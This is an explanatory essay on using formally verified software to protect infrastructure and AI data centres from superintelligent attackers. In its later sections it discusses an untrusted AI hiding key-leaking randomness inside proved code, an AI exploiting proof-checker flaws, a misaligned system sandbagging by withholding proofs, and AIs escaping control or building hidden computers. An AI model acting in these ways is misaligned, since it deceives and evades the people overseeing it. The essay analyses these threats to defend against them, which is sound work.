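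Today's proof tools are designed for human users, who work on a few files at a time. ARIA wants a shared store of programs, specifications and proofs in which thousands of AI agents can work in parallel. The store would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, so every agent could safely build on the others' results. Other teams are developing ways for people to examine the specifications, which are most of what must still be taken on trust.

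The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Ammann cites seL4 and HACMS as evidence that such protection is possible in principle. One funded project, Keystone, involves Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), it will build verified software for running language models. Such software often serves many customers on the same graphics processor, so a failure of isolation could expose one customer's queries to another. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. The programme will end before most such equipment is due for replacement, so its influence will depend on what others build with the tools.

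### What to verify first

RAND, a US research institute, studied the same question in a survey of 23 experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving, published in June 2026. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion of the report, describes its question as whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs". Such a survey can help funders choose projects but cannot show that those projects will work. The RAND-funded attempt to verify WireGuard's Linux code is a more direct test.

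RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for purpose-built data centres that would protect AI models from the most capable governments. The design would divide each data centre into strictly separate parts, some connected by "data diodes", which let information pass in only one direction. Formally verified protocols would govern communication between the parts.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the survey's authors, has called for AI to verify compilers, Linux and the major chips. 80,000 Hours describes him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, which works on the alignment of superintelligent AI. The three targets differ greatly in difficulty. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* recommends compilers as an early target because it is obvious what a correct one should do. The compiled program should refine the source program, just as each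 level of seL4's proof refines the one above. A verified compiler also benefits every program built with it. A chip can be verified against its instruction set, but so far researchers have finished such proofs only for small processors.

Linux is enormous, and its developers never wrote a complete specification, so *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying smaller, widely used programs. Its candidates include Firecracker, Amazon's software for running virtual machines, with about 50,000 lines of code, and KVM, the part of Linux that lets it host virtual machines, with about 150,000. Under the article's rule that effort grows with the square of the number of lines, and with the 16-fold speed-up estimated for the xv6 kernel, verifying Firecracker would take about 31 person-years and KVM about 280. Forty people could therefore verify Firecracker in less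 than a year and KVM in about seven years.

Proving Firecracker or KVM correct would not be enough to isolate one cloud customer from another. Firecracker relies on KVM, and KVM shares its memory with the rest of the Linux kernel, so a fault elsewhere in Linux could still corrupt both. This is a reason to start with a small kernel such as seL4 and move existing software onto it, even though proofs about popular programs would reach more users sooner.

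*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also recommends spending on other defences that work sooner and scale to larger programs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that proofs are unlikely to remove every risk, but that securing even part of a system gives an AI agent fewer ways to attack it.

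### Where a stronger attacker would turn

If an attacker harms the signing device even though the theorem is true, there are two possibilities. Either an assumption in *A* is false, or the harm is one that the theorem does not exclude. A superintelligent attacker would therefore leave the proved code alone and look for:

- a physical effect or hardware fault that breaks an assumption;
- a harmful action that the specification allows because its authors did not think of it;
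- a permitted channel, such as N's right to send K documents to sign;
- a person who can change the access policy or reveal a password.

Searches for bugs in verified software have already found some in code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic reported such problems in seL4, and a similar flaw in Lean's runtime affected the verified version of zlib. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the limits of proofs, distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and the real world. A correctness proof closes the gap between the specification and the implementation, but an attacker can still exploit a gap between the desired properties and the specification, or between the implementation and the real world.

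Many systems have no written specification that a proof could use, which is the problem Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* is named after. AI can draft one, but someone still has to decide, for example, whether K should sign a payment order late at night or only during working hours.

How much a proof helps depends on how hard these other routes are. Suppose an attacker can get in through faulty code, through hardware or through people, with independent probabilities *c*, *h* and *p*. The chance that at least one route works is:

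1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)

With *c* = 90%, *h* = 10% and *p* = 30%, the chance is about 94%. If proofs reduce *c* to zero, it falls to 37%. But if the attacker can deceive the staff 90% of the time (*p* = 90%), proofs reduce the chance only from 99% to 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a proved kernel helps most when combined with good hardware and strict rules about who can change the policy.

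The remaining routes also tend to take an attacker more effort. A single flaw in Linux may expose millions of machines at once, while disturbing memory cells requires knowledge of a particular chip, and deceiving an administrator usually gives access to only one organisation. The defender's advantage would shrink if an AI system could hold thousands of persuasive conversations at once. Designers can partly compensate by requiring several people to approve a change, or by building systems in which no single person can grant access to the signing key.

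Unknown physical effects are harder to prepare for. Researchers first reported the Rowhammer effect in 2014, five years after seL4's correctness proof was completed, and a superintelligent attacker might discover others. The proofs therefore support the claim that such an attacker could not break in through verified code, but it might still break in another way. This protection still matters because faulty code is currently the easiest way in.

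### Physical systems and harm to others

Power stations and water systems are partly physical, and Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets". Omohundro replies that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience. Another participant points out that engineers cannot derive most practical results from those laws. Somebody who knew only quantum theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure without measuring it. This seems more relevant than whether the laws are complete, since a proof about a pump must start from a usable model of the pump.

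Omohundro also gives a more practical answer. Engineers already use measured values, such as the thickness of lubricants and the strength of ball bearings, to calculate a limit on the probability of failure. A proof assistant could check those calculations.

For example, suppose a water tank is 100 centimetres deep. A controller closes the inlet whenever the level *h* is at or above 80 centimetres, and the level can rise by at most 5 centimetres between checks. Define:

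*B*(*h*) = *h* − 85

If *B* is zero or less at one check, it is also zero or less at the next, because a level below 80 centimetres can rise only to just below 85, and the inlet is closed when the level is between 80 and 85. So a tank that starts below 85 centimetres never overflows. *B* is called a barrier function, and the argument works like those for the invariants in seL4's proof. Ammann lists barrier functions among the evidence that ARIA wants its tools to handle. For complicated systems, AI can search for a suitable function and a simpler program can check it.

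The proof fails if the valve sticks or a flood fills the tank faster than the model allows. Engineers can include random failures by limiting the added risk instead of ruling it out:

Pr(harm with the controller) − Pr(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

But measured probabilities are reliable only if future conditions resemble those of the tests, as Omohundro acknowledges. An attacker will try to create different conditions. If the attacker can damage the valve, the valve's record of normal failures is little help in predicting how often it will fail.

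A further objection is that harm to other people's systems is hard to rule out by proof. A programmer can specify that a program never writes outside its own memory, but it is much harder to specify that the program never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown fault in a database on the internet. The proof would need a description of every system the program might affect, and a similar proof for a piece of synthetic DNA would need a description of human biology.

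This is a strong argument against proving that a powerful AI system is harmless. It is much weaker against defensible boundaries, because the database's owner has the code, knows what the database should do, and can prove that no series of requests will corrupt it. Omohundro accepts this distinction when describing the aim as protecting infrastructure from AI. But the approach protects only those who adopt it, and nobody can apply it to a person's immune system.

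### Institutions that move slowly

Better proof tools will not be enough to get organisations to install verified software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites miTLS, a verified library for secure internet connections that took ten years to develop. Few developers use it, partly because they would have to rewrite programs that rely on OpenSSL, the popular alternative. Everyone would benefit from verified public libraries, but the cost falls mainly on their maintainers. Many banks and government offices also depend on COBOL, an old programming language with so many variants that researchers lack a complete mathematical definition on which to base proofs.

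*What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, 2026) proposes that governments make verification a national mission, which could help with the cost. AI can help with compatibility by giving verified code the same interface as the library it replaces. Even with both, operators would need to inspect and restart equipment that has to run day and night.

Forecasts about the technology have been more accurate than forecasts about adoption. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and it now does. On adoption, he concedes that old systems will remain vulnerable during the transition, which may bring "great hardship and loss of life".

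If superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, most critical infrastructure will still run on older software. For this period, CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that businesses strengthen their defences within months by using AI to find and fix flaws. This complements the move to verified kernels and capability hardware, since patches protect existing machines while engineers build their replacements. The two strategies compete mainly for money and skilled people.

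Verified systems could spread sooner in the data centres that run AI. Operators are building many new ones, so they do not have to wait for old equipment to wear out, and a few companies choose the software. Isolation would also do most there to limit what an AI system can reach. Keystone and RAND's secure data centre both fit an approach that starts with data centres, although neither would directly protect a water company's old controllers.

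### When the author of the proof cannot be trusted

A superintelligent AI might write most of the proofs, and it might have reasons to deceive the people who use them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes ARIA's answer to this problem, which is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The AI does the difficult search, and a small program checks the result. Tegmark mentions a checker of only 300 lines, which people can read in full. Omohundro wants to apply the same pattern to hardware designs and control decisions, so that people could safely use ideas from an AI they do not trust.

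The pattern works only for properties that people have stated. Suppose an AI system writes K, the key store, and proves that it returns a valid signature for every approved document. Some signature methods include a random number in each signature. The AI system could write K to choose numbers that look random but reveal parts of the signing key to anyone who knows how they were chosen. Every signature would still be valid, so the theorem would be true. Requiring a method in which the key and the document completely determine the signature would prevent this, but someone has to recognise the danger first.

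An honest author is unlikely to trigger a flaw in the proof checker by accident, but a capable AI system could search for one. Checking each proof with two or more independently written programs would make such a flaw much harder to exploit, since the same false proof would have to pass all of them.

Ammann treats the problem as partly open. ARIA's approach assumes that AI agents can speed up the work without being blindly trusted, but how much they help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. A misaligned system could withhold a proof by appearing unable to find it. The programme therefore continues to monitor whether leading models are likely to remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

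### Boundaries that also protect bad actors

A boundary that holds regardless of the other party's intentions also keeps out the police. Criminals could run a verified system that investigators cannot break into, and so could an AI system that had escaped human control.

Whether stronger boundaries help depends on who controls the machine. On seL4, the program that hands out capabilities at start-up can also revoke them, so an owner who keeps that power can stop a confined AI agent at any time. Stronger boundaries therefore help people contain AI on machines they control, but they do harm when the owner is a hostile person or AI system, because they remove flaws that outsiders might have used to stop that owner.

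One critic of Omohundro's proposal imagines an AI system that builds its own hidden computers, perhaps underground, and never touches the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem. One possible response is a network of sensors, each with a proof that it sends no information unless it detects a specified danger, such as an undeclared data centre. Rival countries might accept such sensors because they could verify that the sensors were not spying on anything else. Omohundro admits that he does not yet understand well how this would work in practice.

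The proposals disagree about what secure infrastructure should lead to. Omohundro's designs for a peaceful long-term future require every AI system to operate under a single, formally verified infrastructure. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson want many independent centres of power, partly because whoever controlled a single system would control everyone. Proving that a single infrastructure enforces its rules would not settle who should write them.
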